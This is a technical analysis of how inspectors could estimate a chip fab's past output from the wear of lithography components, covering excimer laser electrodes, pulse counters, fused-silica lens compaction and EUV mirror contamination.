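In Tsushima and colleagues' example, the electrodes are worn out after 190 billion joules. At 2.5 joules a pulse, the figure for the older KrF chamber, that would be 76 billion pulses. The lasers differ, but the result is close to the chamber lives Gigaphoton has published.

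The formula also shows why the same amount of wear can come from different numbers of pulses. A pulse at 10 percent higher voltage puts in 21 percent more energy and causes about 21 percent more wear. Chipmakers wanted lasers that could switch between 10 and 20 millijoules of light per pulse. The voltage also rises as a chamber ages, so late pulses tend to wear the electrodes more than early ones.

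Of the three quantities in the formula, *R* looks the easiest to measure. In the older chambers the electrodes were about 3 centimetres wide but the discharge used only 3 or 4 millimetres of that width, so the metal on either side would show the original height of the surface. New electrodes go through a burn-in of about 500 million pulses, which leaves craters about 5 micrometres deep. At a wear rate of half a millimetre per 10 billion pulses, that depth corresponds to only 100 million pulses, so the craters would hardly affect the result. The fluoride crust would matter more because it protects some areas and speeds up erosion in others, so the examiner would have to map the whole surface instead of measuring its depth at one point.

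The wear per joule, α, is harder to establish because it depends on how the manufacturer made the electrode. Ujazdowski and colleagues found that fluorine attacks copper alloys along the boundaries between metal grains. They reduced the damage by heating the finished anode to 830°C for about 12 hours, which enlarges the grains, and by changing the alloy from brass to aluminium bronze. Morton and colleagues ran new electrodes in fluorine-free gas before normal use. In tests equivalent to 10 billion pulses, this treatment cut erosion by about half. An examiner who didn't know about the treatment would have estimated only about half the true number of pulses.

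A laboratory could identify the alloy and the grain size, and perhaps recognise the regular pattern of peaks and craters that the fluorine-free treatment produces. Calibrating on chambers of the same model with reliable pulse counts would be safer, but even these chambers differ from one another. *Training Data Creation Method, Machine Learning Method, Consumable Management Device* gives this as a reason why a fixed pulse limit works badly, since some chambers fail early and stop the production line, while fabs discard others that are still usable.

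The average energy per pulse, *Ē*, would come from the laser's logs. Without them, the examiner would know only the range of settings the machine allows. Rokitski and colleagues describe a Cymer design that switches between 90 and 120 watts by absorbing some of the light inside the amplifier, while the discharge conditions stay the same. Electrode wear in such a laser should follow the number of pulses more closely, but the same wear could correspond to a quarter less light if the laser ran at 90 watts instead of 120.

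Nobody appears to have tested how well an examiner could do this. If *R* were known to within 3 percent, α and *Ē* to within 10 percent each, and the errors were independent, the pulse count would be uncertain by √(3² + 10² + 10²), or about 14 percent. With that uncertainty, an examiner could easily detect that a fab had declared half of its true output, but could not set the baseline for a 90 percent cut in chips precisely enough. Examining many chambers would average out the differences between them, but not any error in the shared value of α.

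The voltage and gas pressure of a running laser also indicate wear, but less precisely. In an example from the Gigaphoton application, a chamber's deterioration is sorted into ten levels, so each level would span 7 billion pulses for a chamber that lasts 70 billion. The voltage and pressure also fluctuate so much that the application suggests averaging them over about a week. More importantly, its software uses a known pulse count to predict the chamber's remaining life, whereas an inspector would want to work out the count from the deterioration. Other parts also make the readings harder to interpret. According to *The development of a machine learning-based excimer laser performance simulator* (2023), engineers who forecast a laser's performance have to consider each consumable part, the operating settings, and how they all interact.

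Damage to the optics could provide a separate estimate. Tsushima, Wakabayashi and colleagues propose judging an optical element's remaining life by adding up the light energy it has absorbed. An examiner could try to work backwards from the damage to the energy absorbed. The advantage is that this damage depends on the light itself, not on the electricity used to make it.

### Why wear per pulse keeps falling

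Since about 2000, manufacturers have made chambers last many times longer. Enami, Wakabayashi and colleagues (2000), in *Highly durable low CoO mass production version of 2-kHz ArF excimer laser*, reported extending an ArF laser's durability to 5 billion pulses. Ujazdowski and colleagues put the life of brass electrodes at only about 2 billion pulses in an ArF laser and 4 billion in a KrF laser, although the same patent also gives the life of existing chambers as 5 to 10 billion. They expected about 15 billion from their own anode, in which a narrow replaceable strip called an erosion pad takes the wear.

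Gigaphoton (2011) announced a chamber that lasted 60 billion pulses, which it described as 1.5 times the life of a conventional one. That implies a conventional chamber lasted 40 billion. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) reports that new electrodes extended the life of Gigaphoton's chamber from 60 to 70 billion pulses. A new optical design extended the life of the line-narrowing module from 60 to 110 billion pulses.

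If chambers of every design reach the end of their lives after about the same amount of wear, wear per pulse fell by a factor of 14 between 2000 and 2018. An examiner who applied the old rate to a newer chamber that had fired 70 billion pulses would report only 5 billion. Reactor graphite changes more predictably. How readily boron-10 absorbs a neutron depends on the neutron's energy, so the rate of change differs between reactors, but analysts can calculate it from the reactor's design and temperature.

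The model of a laser is also not enough to establish how quickly its chamber wore. Gigaphoton offered its 60-billion-pulse chamber as an upgrade for lasers that customers already owned. Cymer also offered a redesigned chamber as an upgrade, which extended the service interval of its ArF lasers from 30 to 40 billion pulses (Cymer, 2017). The same laser may therefore have used several kinds of chamber over its life, each with its own rate of wear.

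### How much of a laser's life one chamber covers

Cymer's announcement also shows how heavily fabs use these lasers. The earlier interval of 30 billion pulses meant a service every seven to eight months in high-volume fabs. At the middle of that range, the lasers fired about 130 million pulses a day, or 4 billion a month. A laser firing nonstop at 6,000 pulses a second would produce 518 million a day, so these lasers fired about a quarter of the pulses they could have. The laser normally pauses while the scanner moves to the next field or loads another wafer. Morton and colleagues put the comparable share at 30 percent for a KrF laser from about 2000.

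A laser that fires 4 billion pulses a month fires 480 billion in ten years. Over that time it would use up 16 chambers that last 30 billion pulses each, or about seven that last 70 billion. A laser with two chambers at a time would use up twice as many. An inspector who arrived at a random moment would, on average, find a 70-billion-pulse chamber halfway through its life, so its wear would reflect 35 billion pulses, about 7 percent of the ten-year total.

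The line-narrowing module would extend the record further back. One that lasts 110 billion pulses stays in use for a little over two years at this rate, so it usually outlasts the chamber beside it. Suppose a fab says it installed a laser new and has fired it 20 billion times. The chamber shows wear from 20 billion pulses, but the line-narrowing module shows damage from 90 billion. Either the laser has had at least one earlier chamber or the module came from another machine, and the fab would have to explain which. This check needs only rough readings, but it would not reveal anything about the years before the older of the two parts was installed.

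### The laser's own count

Excimer lasers count their own pulses, so an inspector would rarely need to start by examining the metal for wear. The patent *Maintenance strategy control system and monitoring method for gas discharge lasers* describes a control computer with a pulse counter. Its memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, stores a pulse limit for each part whose maintenance depends on pulse count.

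Later systems record much more. The controller that Tsushima and colleagues describe keeps a running total of the energy put into the electrodes. It can detect a chamber replacement by comparing the chamber's serial number with the previous one. It can also load an earlier total for electrodes already used in another laser, so the manufacturer evidently expected parts to move between machines. In *Training Data Creation Method, Machine Learning Method, Consumable Management Device*, each laser sends its pulse count, voltage, gas pressure and pulse energy to a factory computer. When engineers replace a chamber, a server stores the data from that chamber's whole period of use in a file for that type of part.

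Manufacturers also have some of this information, because many customers pay for maintenance according to use. Cymer sells a service contract called OnPulse, under which running costs rise directly with the number of pulses. Laser Focus World (2008) reported that chipmakers had enrolled more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers, with 24-hour remote monitoring. Cymer reported that contracts and service agreements brought in $325 million in 2012, more than twice what it earned from new deep-ultraviolet lasers. Some of its warranties also depended on use.

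Pulse counts are more believable than ordinary production records when a fab pays by the pulse, because the fab would object to a count that was too high and the manufacturer would lose money on one that was too low. The counts are weaker evidence where a fab maintains its own lasers, or where the fab and the manufacturer both answer to the government under inspection.

Inspectors could also estimate a laser's total pulses without access to the fab, by counting the chambers it has used. If a manufacturer's records show that a laser used seven chambers lasting about 70 billion pulses each, it fired roughly 490 billion pulses. Early or late replacements would make this estimate less accurate.

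The worn chambers are harder to find. Cymer charged less for a new part if the customer returned the old one, and it reused metal components from the returned parts. In 2012 it had a plant in South Korea that refurbished chambers from lasers there and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. Ujazdowski and colleagues write that when a chamber has an erosion pad, the factory builds new chambers with the parts that have not deteriorated and scraps what is left of the pad. Refurbishment therefore destroys the part with the best record of use. It also mixes parts of different ages, so an old housing may surround new electrodes.

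### Chinese-made lasers

In 2012, Cymer named Gigaphoton as its only competitor in deep-ultraviolet light sources for lithography. Cymer already had customers and a support office in China. Scanners Chinese fabs imported in that period therefore almost certainly have lasers from one of these two companies. The companies' sales and service records would be outside China.

China has since begun to make its own excimer lasers for lithography, at Beijing RSLaser, for example. Inspectors could not assume that RSLaser's electrodes wear at the same rate as Cymer's or Gigaphoton's, and the purchase and repair records would be in China, the country whose declaration they were checking. A Chinese-made replacement chamber in an imported laser would cause the same difficulty.

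The inspectors could measure the wear rate themselves if China gave them a new chamber and a laser to run it in. Trintchouk and colleagues tested their laser at 6,000 pulses a second for up to 75 percent of the time. At that pace, a test of 10 billion pulses would take about 26 days. They would also have to confirm that the test chamber had the same electrodes as the chambers in the fab, perhaps by cutting up a few from each.

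### The chamber against the six requirements

The table compares the chamber with graphite on the six requirements for a good production record.

| Requirement | Reactor graphite | Discharge chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Stays for the machine's life | Yes, apart from replaceable sleeves | No: fabs replace it after tens of billions of pulses |
| Known starting state | Natural isotope ratios | Fairly good, if the electrodes are new and inspectors know the design |
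| Physics fixes the change per unit of exposure | Yes | No: it depends on the alloy, the treatment and the voltage |
| Change neither levels off nor reverses | Yes, with a suitable element | Metal loss only grows, but fluoride makes it uneven, and fresh gas partly resets the voltage and pressure |
| Only exposure causes the change | Nearly, apart from contamination and leaks | Nearly, but some pulses never reach a wafer |
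| Inspectors can calculate the product | Yes, with a reactor model | Only with the resist doses and the number of passes per wafer |

Pulses that never reach a wafer are probably a minor problem. Burn-in used about 500 million pulses in the older chambers, and factory tests of Cymer's first 6,000-pulse-a-second laser used about 100 million. Together these would be less than 1 percent of a 70-billion-pulse life. The laser also fires some adjustment pulses after each gas exchange.

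Chamber replacement is a much more serious problem. Inspectors can sample the permanent block behind the replaceable graphite sleeves in a Russian reactor, but a discharge chamber has no permanent electrode behind it. To recover the record of earlier years, they would need the old chambers, the laser's logs or the manufacturer's accounts. A state that wanted to hide production could also swap in a less worn chamber before inspectors arrived.

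## Scanner lenses and mirrors that stay in place

The projection lens of a scanner, which shrinks the image of the mask onto the wafer, normally stays in the machine for its whole working life. Most of the lens is silica glass, and 193-nanometre light slowly makes that glass denser. The change is permanent at room temperature, so the lens is the closest thing in a fab to reactor graphite. But the change is hard to convert into a pulse count, because glasses differ widely, the result depends on how the fab ran the scanner, and at the low energy densities inside a real lens some glass expands instead. EUV scanners use mirrors, which also stay in place, but hydrogen keeps cleaning off most of what builds up on them.

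*Assessing Damage for UV-Laser-Resistant Fused Silica* (Moll, 2002) gives the expected life of a lens as about ten years, or 100 to 400 billion pulses. A laser would use up several discharge chambers in that time.

### How light compacts glass

Fused silica is silicon dioxide glass. Its atoms form an irregular network with room to pack more tightly. A photon of 193-nanometre light carries 6.4 electronvolts of energy, but knocking an electron loose in the glass takes about 8.3, according to *193-nm lithographic system lifetimes as limited by UV compaction* (Oldham and Schenker, 1997). One photon therefore isn't enough, but the glass occasionally absorbs two at once. Some bonds then break and re-form, and the network settles into a slightly denser arrangement, a process called compaction. In 1997, nobody knew exactly how the atoms moved.

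Doubling the pulse energy density makes two-photon absorption four times as frequent, because there are twice as many photons and each is twice as likely to coincide with another. Dimming the beam makes these events rarer but never rules them out. *Mechanism of Laser Induced Compaction* gives this as the reason experiments found no threshold below which the glass was safe. Even weak pulses should therefore leave some trace, which is useful for a production record. If the same energy arrives over a longer pulse, fewer photons coincide.

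Researchers combine these effects into a dose:

*D* = *N* × *I*² / τ

Here *N* is the number of pulses in millions, *I* is the pulse energy density in the glass in millijoules per square centimetre, and τ is the pulse length in nanoseconds. The compaction δ, in parts per million, then follows a power law:

δ = *k* × *D*^*x*

The constants *k* and *x* come from experiments. Oldham and Schenker give a typical *k* of 0.2 and an *x* of about 0.7. Ten million pulses of 1 millijoule per square centimetre, each lasting 10 nanoseconds, make a dose of 1 and compact the glass by 0.2 parts per million.

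Because *x* is less than 1, compaction slows as the dose grows, but does not level off within the range that matters for lenses. If *x* is 0.5, a lens in steady use reaches 71 percent of its ten-year compaction in the first five years, so the later years are harder to measure. Compaction is also harder to measure in KrF scanners, because a 193-nanometre pulse compacts silica 20 to 30 times faster than an equal pulse at their wavelength of 248 nanometres.

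### Measuring a few parts per million

An examiner could measure compaction in two ways. The first is interferometry, which compares light that has passed through the glass with a reference beam. Denser glass has a higher refractive index, so it delays the light more. Compaction also shrinks the glass, which leaves a shallow dip in each surface and cancels part of the delay. For glass a centimetre thick with 1 part per million of compaction, Oldham and Schenker calculate that the optical path grows by 2.6 nanometres, or about a seventieth of a wavelength.

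The second method uses birefringence, the dependence of refractive index on the polarisation of light. When only part of a piece of glass shrinks, it pulls on the glass around it, and the stress makes both parts birefringent. The examiner shines polarised light through the piece, maps the stress, and calculates the density change that caused it. This method can detect changes of a few parts per billion, whereas the interferometers of the 1990s could detect only changes of hundreds of parts per billion. The unexposed glass around the beam serves as a reference, although stress left over from manufacture can hide a small change.

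Lee, Piao and colleagues (2000) used both methods on the same two samples in *At-wavelength characterization of DUV-radiation-induced damage in fused silica*. Interferometry at 193 nanometres gave index changes of 1.61 and 1.42 parts per million, while birefringence gave 1.4 and 1.2. They considered this reasonable agreement. It is probably close enough for lens design, but counting pulses would require closer agreement.

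Morton, Sandstrom and Partlo, in *Long life fused silica ultraviolet optical elements*, a Cymer patent from 2000, report that compaction does not reverse at room temperature, even after ten years on the shelf. Strong heat can reverse it, but a lens in normal use never gets nearly that hot. Lee and colleagues found that 35 minutes at 200°C undid about 28 percent of the compaction in one sample, and an hour at 600°C undid almost all of it in the other. Morton and colleagues report little or no recovery after an hour at 400°C, so glasses may also differ in how they respond to heat.

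### The Lincoln Laboratory tests

The most extensive published tests of lens glass come from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which worked with Intel and the chip industry's research consortium SEMATECH. *Testing of Optical Materials for 193-nm Applications* (Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues, 1998) describes an apparatus in which two ArF lasers fired alternately, for a combined 800 pulses a second. Optics split the light into 12 beams, and each beam passed through three samples. The researchers exposed more than 100 samples of silica and calcium fluoride to between 1 and 5 billion pulses each, at 0.2 to 4 millijoules per square centimetre. At 800 pulses a second, a billion pulses take about two weeks.

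They plotted compaction against dose for more than 20 silica samples to see whether one law would fit them all. Each sample followed a power law, but with its own *k* and *x*. One had a *k* of 0.46 and an *x* of 0.43, and another had 0.34 and 0.55. At a dose of 1, the first sample would be about a third more compacted than the second. By a dose of 25, the second would be more compacted, at 2.0 parts per million against 1.8.

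Liberman and colleagues used a dose of 25 to represent ten years of lens exposure at 0.1 millijoules per square centimetre. At that dose, the most compacted samples had changed almost ten times as much as the least compacted. The variation could have come from the individual samples, the grades of glass or the test conditions. They called for more data on whether batches of the same grade behave alike.

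Other results suggest that knowing the grade of glass helps a good deal. Oldham and Schenker found that the rate of damage varied by less than 25 percent either way among commercial glasses made for ultraviolet use. Among experimental glasses, *k* varied nearly eightfold, from 0.084 to 0.66. Estimates of the exponent also vary. *Compaction of fused silica under low-fluence/long-term 193-nm irradiation* (Smith, Borrelli and colleagues, 1997) reports 0.53 for weaker pulses over longer tests, compared with Oldham and Schenker's 0.7.

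### From compaction back to pulses

All of these researchers wanted to predict how long a lens would last. An inspector would have the opposite problem, with a worn lens and an unknown number of pulses. Rearranging the law gives

*N* = (τ / *I*²) × (δ / *k*)^(1/*x*)

The exponent 1/*x* magnifies errors, so a small percentage error in δ or *k* becomes an error 1/*x* times as large in *N*. The table shows the effect for three values of *x* from the published range.

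| Exponent *x* | Error in pulses from a 5% error in compaction | Error in pulses if *k* is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 12% | About 210-fold |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 7% | 27-fold |

The last column shows the most serious problem. If *x* is near 0.5 and the examiner knows nothing about the glass, the tenfold spread in the Lincoln Laboratory samples becomes a hundredfold uncertainty in pulses. The same compaction could mean 4 billion pulses or 400 billion. With a known commercial grade, a *k* 25 percent too low would make the estimate about 1.8 times too high. The disagreement between measuring methods also grows. For the two samples that Lee and colleagues tested, interferometry would imply 32 and 40 percent more pulses than birefringence.

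A small error in the exponent *x* can cause a large error in the estimated pulse count when the calibration test is much shorter than the life of the lens. Suppose an examiner measures the compaction of matching glass after 1 billion pulses and finds that the lens has compacted ten times as much. If *x* is 0.5, the lens has received 100 billion pulses. If *x* is 0.55, it has received 66 billion, and if *x* is 0.45, it has received 167 billion.

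Glass has no equivalent of graphite's natural isotope ratios, so someone has to measure *k* and *x* for the particular glass in the lens.

### Why operating history matters

Even with perfect constants, the examiner would recover only the dose *D*. To convert *D* into a number of pulses, they would also need to know how strong the pulses were. Suppose a fab prints a resist that needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre with 60 pulses of 0.5 each, then changes to 120 pulses of 0.25. The number of pulses per field doubles, but *I*² falls to a quarter, so each wafer adds half as much to the dose in the lens, and the fab could print twice as many wafers for the same compaction.

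Inspectors could reduce this problem by estimating the total light through the lens instead of the number of pulses. The total energy per unit area is *N* × *I*, which equals *D* × τ / *I*. A 10 percent error in *I* then causes an error of about 10 percent in total light, compared with about 20 percent in the pulse count. Total light is also closer to what inspectors want to know, because the number of wafers depends on the total light and the resist dose, not on the number of pulses.

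Pulse length has a simpler effect. Morton, Sandstrom and Partlo found that 13-nanosecond pulses compacted glass by the same amount as 30-nanosecond pulses of similar energy in about half as many shots. Sandstrom, Morton and Duffey (1999), in *Dependence of compaction in fused silica on laser pulsewidth at 248 nm*, complain that earlier experimenters had not controlled pulse length well, which makes the published constants less reliable. If a fab modified its laser to lengthen its pulses, the examiner would need to know when.

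The energy density also varies within the lens. Light spreads out through the wide elements in the middle and converges towards the wafer, so the last few elements compact fastest. How the light spreads depends on the illumination setting, which controls the range of angles at which light reaches the mask. When Oldham and Schenker changed this setting in a model lens, its predicted life rose from four months to ten. A mostly clear mask also lets more light into the lens than a mostly dark one. The compaction in a lens that has printed many different layers is therefore the combined result of many patterns of exposure.

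A second Lincoln Laboratory experiment suggests that *D* does not account for everything, and that the examiner therefore cannot simply add up the doses from these different uses. *Excimer-laser-induced densification of fused silica* (Liberman, 1999) exposed 12 samples of two grades at the same time, at energy densities that varied a hundredfold. The constants changed with energy density, so two lenses with the same total dose could compact by different amounts if one received it in stronger pulses.

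### Glass that expands

Most of these tests used stronger pulses than a projection lens receives, to get results sooner. According to Moll, the light in a projection lens is typically 0.1 millijoules per square centimetre per pulse or less. Van Peski, Morton and Bor (2000), in *Behavior of fused silica irradiated by low level 193 nm excimer laser*, tested glass from seven suppliers at that level for up to 40 billion pulses. After tens of billions of pulses, the optical path through the exposed glass had become shorter, whereas compaction makes it longer. When they exposed separate areas of two samples to 3 millijoules per square centimetre, the path grew longer as usual.

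Moll's explanation is that weak light also makes the glass expand. Hydrogen dissolved in the glass helps form hydroxyl groups (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom attached to silicon), which lower the glass's density. Compaction happens at the same time, but expansion can outweigh it at low energy densities. The new groups also raise the refractive index directly, which partly masks the expansion in interferometer measurements.

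*Lifetime Modeling of Laser-Induced Density and Refractive Index Changes in Fused Silica* (Moll, 2003) combines the three effects in one model. As pulses accumulate, the distortion of the light first becomes negative, then rises through zero and becomes positive. A slightly negative reading could therefore come from a lightly used lens or a heavily used one, and a reading of zero could come from a new lens or one at the crossing point. Some isotope ratios in reactors reverse in a similar way.

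The remedy here is also to measure several things at once. Birefringence responds only to the density change, while interferometry responds to both the density change and the direct index change. In one of Moll's samples, interferometry at the same spot showed a shorter path at 633 nanometres and a longer one at 193 nanometres. Each of the three effects depends differently on energy density, so an examiner who could separate them might be able to estimate the energy density as well as the number of pulses, although nobody appears to have tried this.

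Wear should be easier to measure in some newer glass. The 2017 patent *Optical component made of quartz glass* describes silica with few hydroxyl groups and a controlled amount of hydrogen. After 5 billion pulses, the change in its refractive index at 193 nanometres is less than 1.7 times the change at 633 nanometres. Because this ratio stays almost constant as exposure continues, a simple measurement with red light is enough to work out the change at 193 nanometres. However, the test pulses were 0.5 millijoules per square centimetre, about five times as strong as those in a typical projection lens.

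### Elements with a different record or none

Manufacturers make some lens elements from calcium fluoride instead of silica, mainly so that the lens brings slightly different wavelengths to the same focus. Oldham and Schenker expect this crystal to be free of compaction. They discuss using it for the elements nearest the wafer, as well as a suggestion from others to make those elements easy to replace. They expect either measure to be of limited use, because even modest compaction in elements further from the wafer noticeably distorts the image. Still, the elements exposed to the most intense light would contain no compaction record if they were calcium fluoride, or only a recent one if they had been replaced.

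Treatment during manufacture could also mislead an examiner. Morton, Sandstrom and Partlo propose compacting the glass with strong pulses before the manufacturer shapes it into a lens. This does no optical harm, because the treatment is uniform and comes before the final polishing. Later pulses then change the glass much less. By their formula, a dose of about 11 changes the index of untreated glass by 0.5 parts per million. Glass that has already received a dose of 100 needs a further 70 to change by the same amount. An examiner who mistook treated glass for untreated would underestimate the later dose more than sixfold.

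Light also creates colour centres, which are broken bonds in the glass that absorb ultraviolet light. They are easy to detect because they make the lens less transparent, but they are a poor way to count pulses. In the Lincoln Laboratory tests, similar doses caused up to 40 times more absorption in some grades of silica than in others. In many samples, absorption fell during the first 100 million pulses before rising again, and in some it later levelled off. Colour centres can also disappear when they react with hydrogen in the glass, and an hour at 400°C removed all of them from one of Cymer's samples.

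Colour centres might still help the examiner estimate *I*, which the compaction law requires, because Moll's model predicts that absorption eventually settles at a level that depends on the pulse energy density. But Moll expects a projection lens to need tens to hundreds of billions of pulses to reach that level, and some elements may never reach it.

### Examining a real lens

The easiest approach would be to send light through the lens while it is in the scanner and measure the distortion, but the signal would be small. Oldham and Schenker treat a lens as worn out when compaction has added an average distortion of a twentieth of a wavelength, or about 10 nanometres. To measure this to within 5 percent, inspectors would need to detect changes of half a nanometre and have an equally precise measurement from when the lens was new.

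Other effects could mimic or hide wear. The patent *Optical system, especially a projection light facility for microlithography* notes that compaction distorts the image in much the same way as uneven heating by the beam. Inspectors could let the lens cool before measuring it. But some scanners have adjustable elements that correct such distortions, so inspectors would also have to find out how far these had moved since installation. And because the light passes through every element in turn, expansion in one could cancel compaction in another.

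Inspectors could take the lens apart to map the birefringence of each element separately. This would put the scanner out of use, probably for a long time, and a state would be unlikely to permit it for more than a few machines. Inspectors might get better access to scanners that a fab had already retired.

Either way, they would need to calibrate the glass, ideally by exposing reserved blanks (unused pieces from the same melt as the lens) to a known number of pulses and measuring *k* and *x* directly. Lee and colleagues' samples, which were all of one type from a single manufacturer, offer a small check on this approach. Based on exposure times and laser powers, the first sample received 1.29 times the dose of the second, and the interferometer readings give the same ratio if *x* is 0.5. Two samples are weak evidence, and an *x* of 0.7 would give 1.20, but the result suggests that comparing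 glass of the same type and manufacturer removes much of the uncertainty.

Calibrating under realistic conditions would be slow. Corning's test system exposes up to 25 samples at 2,000 pulses a second, so 100 billion pulses would take about 19 months. Raising the energy density from 0.1 to 1 millijoule per square centimetre would deliver the same dose in six days, but the samples might then compact even though the lens had expanded. Mühlig and Bublitz (2014), in *Accelerated lifetime testing of fused silica for deep ultraviolet laser applications revised*, sped up the growth of absorption by cooling samples with liquid nitrogen, but found that the amount of acceleration differed strongly between types of glass.

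If nobody kept a blank, inspectors might be able to cut a small sample from the rim of an element, where little light reaches. If they couldn't, they would need the glass supplier's records of the melt the element came from. For scanners that China imported, the lens manufacturer and its records would be abroad.

A rough calculation shows what good calibration might achieve. It assumes that *x* is exactly 0.5, expansion is negligible, and inspectors know the compaction to within 5 percent, *k* and *I* to within 10 percent each, and τ to within 5 percent. If the errors are independent, the number of pulses is uncertain by √(10² + 20² + 20² + 5²), or about 30 percent. The total light is uncertain by √(10² + 20² + 10² + 5²), or 25 percent. This is less precise than the 14 percent estimated for a discharge chamber, but it covers the scanner's whole life instead of the year or so since the chamber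 was last replaced. This precision would be enough to challenge a fab that had declared half of its true output.

### Mirrors in EUV scanners

An EUV scanner has about ten mirrors between the light source and the wafer, not counting the collector mirror in the source. Each is a block of glass or glass-ceramic with a reflective stack of thin molybdenum and silicon layers, often under a protective cap 1.5 to 2 nanometres thick. *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016), an ASML presentation, reports that five atomic layers of carbon, or a fifth of a layer of tin, reduce a mirror's reflectivity by 1 percent. If every mirror loses 1 percent, the scanner loses about 10 percent of its productivity.

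Traces of hydrocarbons in the vacuum stick to the mirror, and EUV light breaks them up, leaving carbon behind. In weak light, the carbon grows at a rate proportional to the light's intensity. Strong light breaks up the molecules as fast as they arrive, so the growth rate depends only on how dirty the vacuum is. The carbon's thickness would then depend on how long the light had been on and how clean the vacuum was, but not on the light's intensity. At the level of cleanliness van Kampen uses as an example, carbon grows by about 0.01 nanometres a day, or nearly 4 nanometres a year.

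Water vapour can counteract carbon build-up. EUV light splits water molecules on the mirror's surface, and the oxygen removes carbon but can also oxidise the mirror. In van Kampen's model, carbon builds up below a certain light intensity and oxidation dominates above it. A single mirror could therefore have carbon where the light is dimmer and oxide where it is brighter.

Manufacturers prevent most of this by filling the scanner with hydrogen at about 5 pascals, one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) describes how each EUV pulse turns some of the gas into a plasma, which keeps the mirrors clean while the scanner runs. Hydrogen combines with carbon to form methane, and it removes oxygen from metal oxides to form water. The EUV light that would leave a record on the mirrors therefore also helps remove it. *Dynamics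 of H atoms surface recombination in low-temperature plasma* (2022) gives the required life of projection mirrors as up to about 30,000 hours. At 50,000 pulses a second, a mirror could receive as many as 5.4 trillion pulses in that time and might still have almost no carbon on it at the end.

Cleaning does not always restore a mirror completely. Oizumi, Yamanashi and colleagues removed all the carbon from test mirrors with hydrogen atoms from a hot tungsten wire. In van Kampen's examples, hydrogen fully restored oxidised ruthenium caps, except where deep oxidation left some residue. Harsher cleaning can also damage the mirrors. *Studies of EUV contamination mitigation* (2002) reports that an oxygen plasma removed carbon about six times faster than a hydrogen plasma, but both treatments reduced the mirrors' reflectivity. Any permanent loss of reflectivity would therefore depend heavily on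 leaks and on how the fab cleaned the mirrors, so it could not give a reliable count of pulses.

The glass under the reflective layers is more promising. In *Reflective Optical Element for the EUV Wavelength Range*, a patent application from the optics manufacturer Zeiss, Weiss, Kerwien and colleagues (2014) report that EUV light can make the glass denser by a few percent by volume over the long term. That is thousands of times more than the compaction in an ArF lens, although it affects only the top 5 micrometres or so. The change might also be easier to interpret, because it should depend on the total light rather than on *I*². An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, far more than silica needs to release an electron, so two photons don't have to be absorbed together.

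Unfortunately for inspectors, manufacturers have a strong reason to prevent this change. If the top micrometre of glass became 2 percent thinner, the surface would sink by 20 nanometres, more than a wavelength of EUV light. It would also sink unevenly, because the light is uneven. Weiss and colleagues propose adding a layer more than 50 nanometres thick that lets less than 2 percent of the light through to the glass. Alternatively, the manufacturer can compact the surface with an electron beam beforehand, so that EUV light has no further effect.

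Manufacturers also use compaction to correct a mirror's shape. *Method for producing a reflecting optical element of a projection exposure apparatus* (2021) describes compacting selected areas with an electron beam, followed by gentle heating that reverses part of the compaction and leaves the rest more stable. The method also works on finished mirrors. An examiner who found dense glass under a used mirror would therefore need the manufacturer's measurements to know how much of the compaction came from EUV light.

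## EUV collector mirrors and their loss of reflectivity

The collector mirror, which gathers light from the tin plasma, wears far faster than the scanner's mirrors because tin keeps landing on it. Manufacturers publish the damage as the percentage of reflectivity lost per billion pulses, but dividing a mirror's measured loss by this rate gives an unreliable pulse count. The published rate for ASML's sources fell twelvefold between 2016 and 2021, so the same loss can correspond to very different numbers of pulses. Fabs also replace the mirror after weeks or months and have it cleaned or recoated, after which it may show almost nothing of its earlier use.

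### How the collector works

Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013), in *LPP collector mirrors*, describe the collector as a bowl more than 66 centimetres across and 15 centimetres deep that weighs over 40 kilograms. Most of them worked for optiX fab, a German company that coats and refurbishes these mirrors. The bowl's surface is part of an ellipsoid, so light that starts at one of its two focal points reflects to the other. The laser hits the tin at the first focal point, and the second is at a small opening into the scanner. The mirror faces upwards near the bottom of the source vessel, and the laser beam reaches the tin through a hole in the mirror's centre.

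The reflective coating consists of about 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, the same kind used on the scanner's mirrors. Each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength of the light. Every boundary reflects a little, and the spacing keeps the reflections in step so that they add up. The coating process must hold each pair's thickness to within about 0.015 nanometres. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*, by Panici and Ruzic, gives a reflectivity of 74 percent for a perfect stack and about 70 percent for the best real ones. A whole collector reflects less, partly because light strikes its outer parts at a slant. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gives 41 percent for the collector in ASML's 250-watt source.

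The light source turns 50,000 tin droplets a second into plasma in front of the mirror. Besides light, the plasma throws out fast tin ions, slower atoms, vapour and tiny particles of liquid tin. ASML fills the vessel with hydrogen at about 100 pascals, some 20 times the pressure in the scanner, and keeps the gas flowing away from the mirror. The hydrogen slows the ions and carries off the vapour. More gas would stop more tin but also absorb more light. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) puts the acceptable loss of light to the gas at 20 to 30 percent.

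Gigaphoton adds magnets to its EUV sources to steer ions away from the mirror. In one test that Panici and Ruzic describe, a strong magnetic field removed almost all of the ion signal but hardly changed how fast tin built up. About 99 percent of the debris had no electric charge, so the field could not deflect it.

### How the mirror degrades

Tin deposits cause most of the loss of reflectivity. Some of the tin comes straight from the plasma, but some sticks to the vessel walls first and comes loose later. Because the mirror faces upwards, tin can also drip onto it. Panici and Ruzic attribute most of the damage to these larger pieces, since hydrogen molecules are too light to stop them.

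Drips are a particular problem when estimating pulse counts from mirror wear because they can happen at any time, while vapour from the plasma arrives fairly steadily. A splash that covers 5 percent of the mirror immediately removes roughly 5 percent of its reflectivity. At ASML's 2021 rate, ordinary wear would take 100 billion pulses to cause the same loss.

Fast ions damage the mirror less often, but the damage lasts longer. Some have energies of several thousand electronvolts, enough to sputter atoms off the mirror, just as ions sputter atoms off the electrodes of an excimer laser. Others lodge inside the coating. A manufacturer could add spare layers for the ions to wear away, but the bombardment also roughens and mixes the layers underneath, so the spare layers would not help much.

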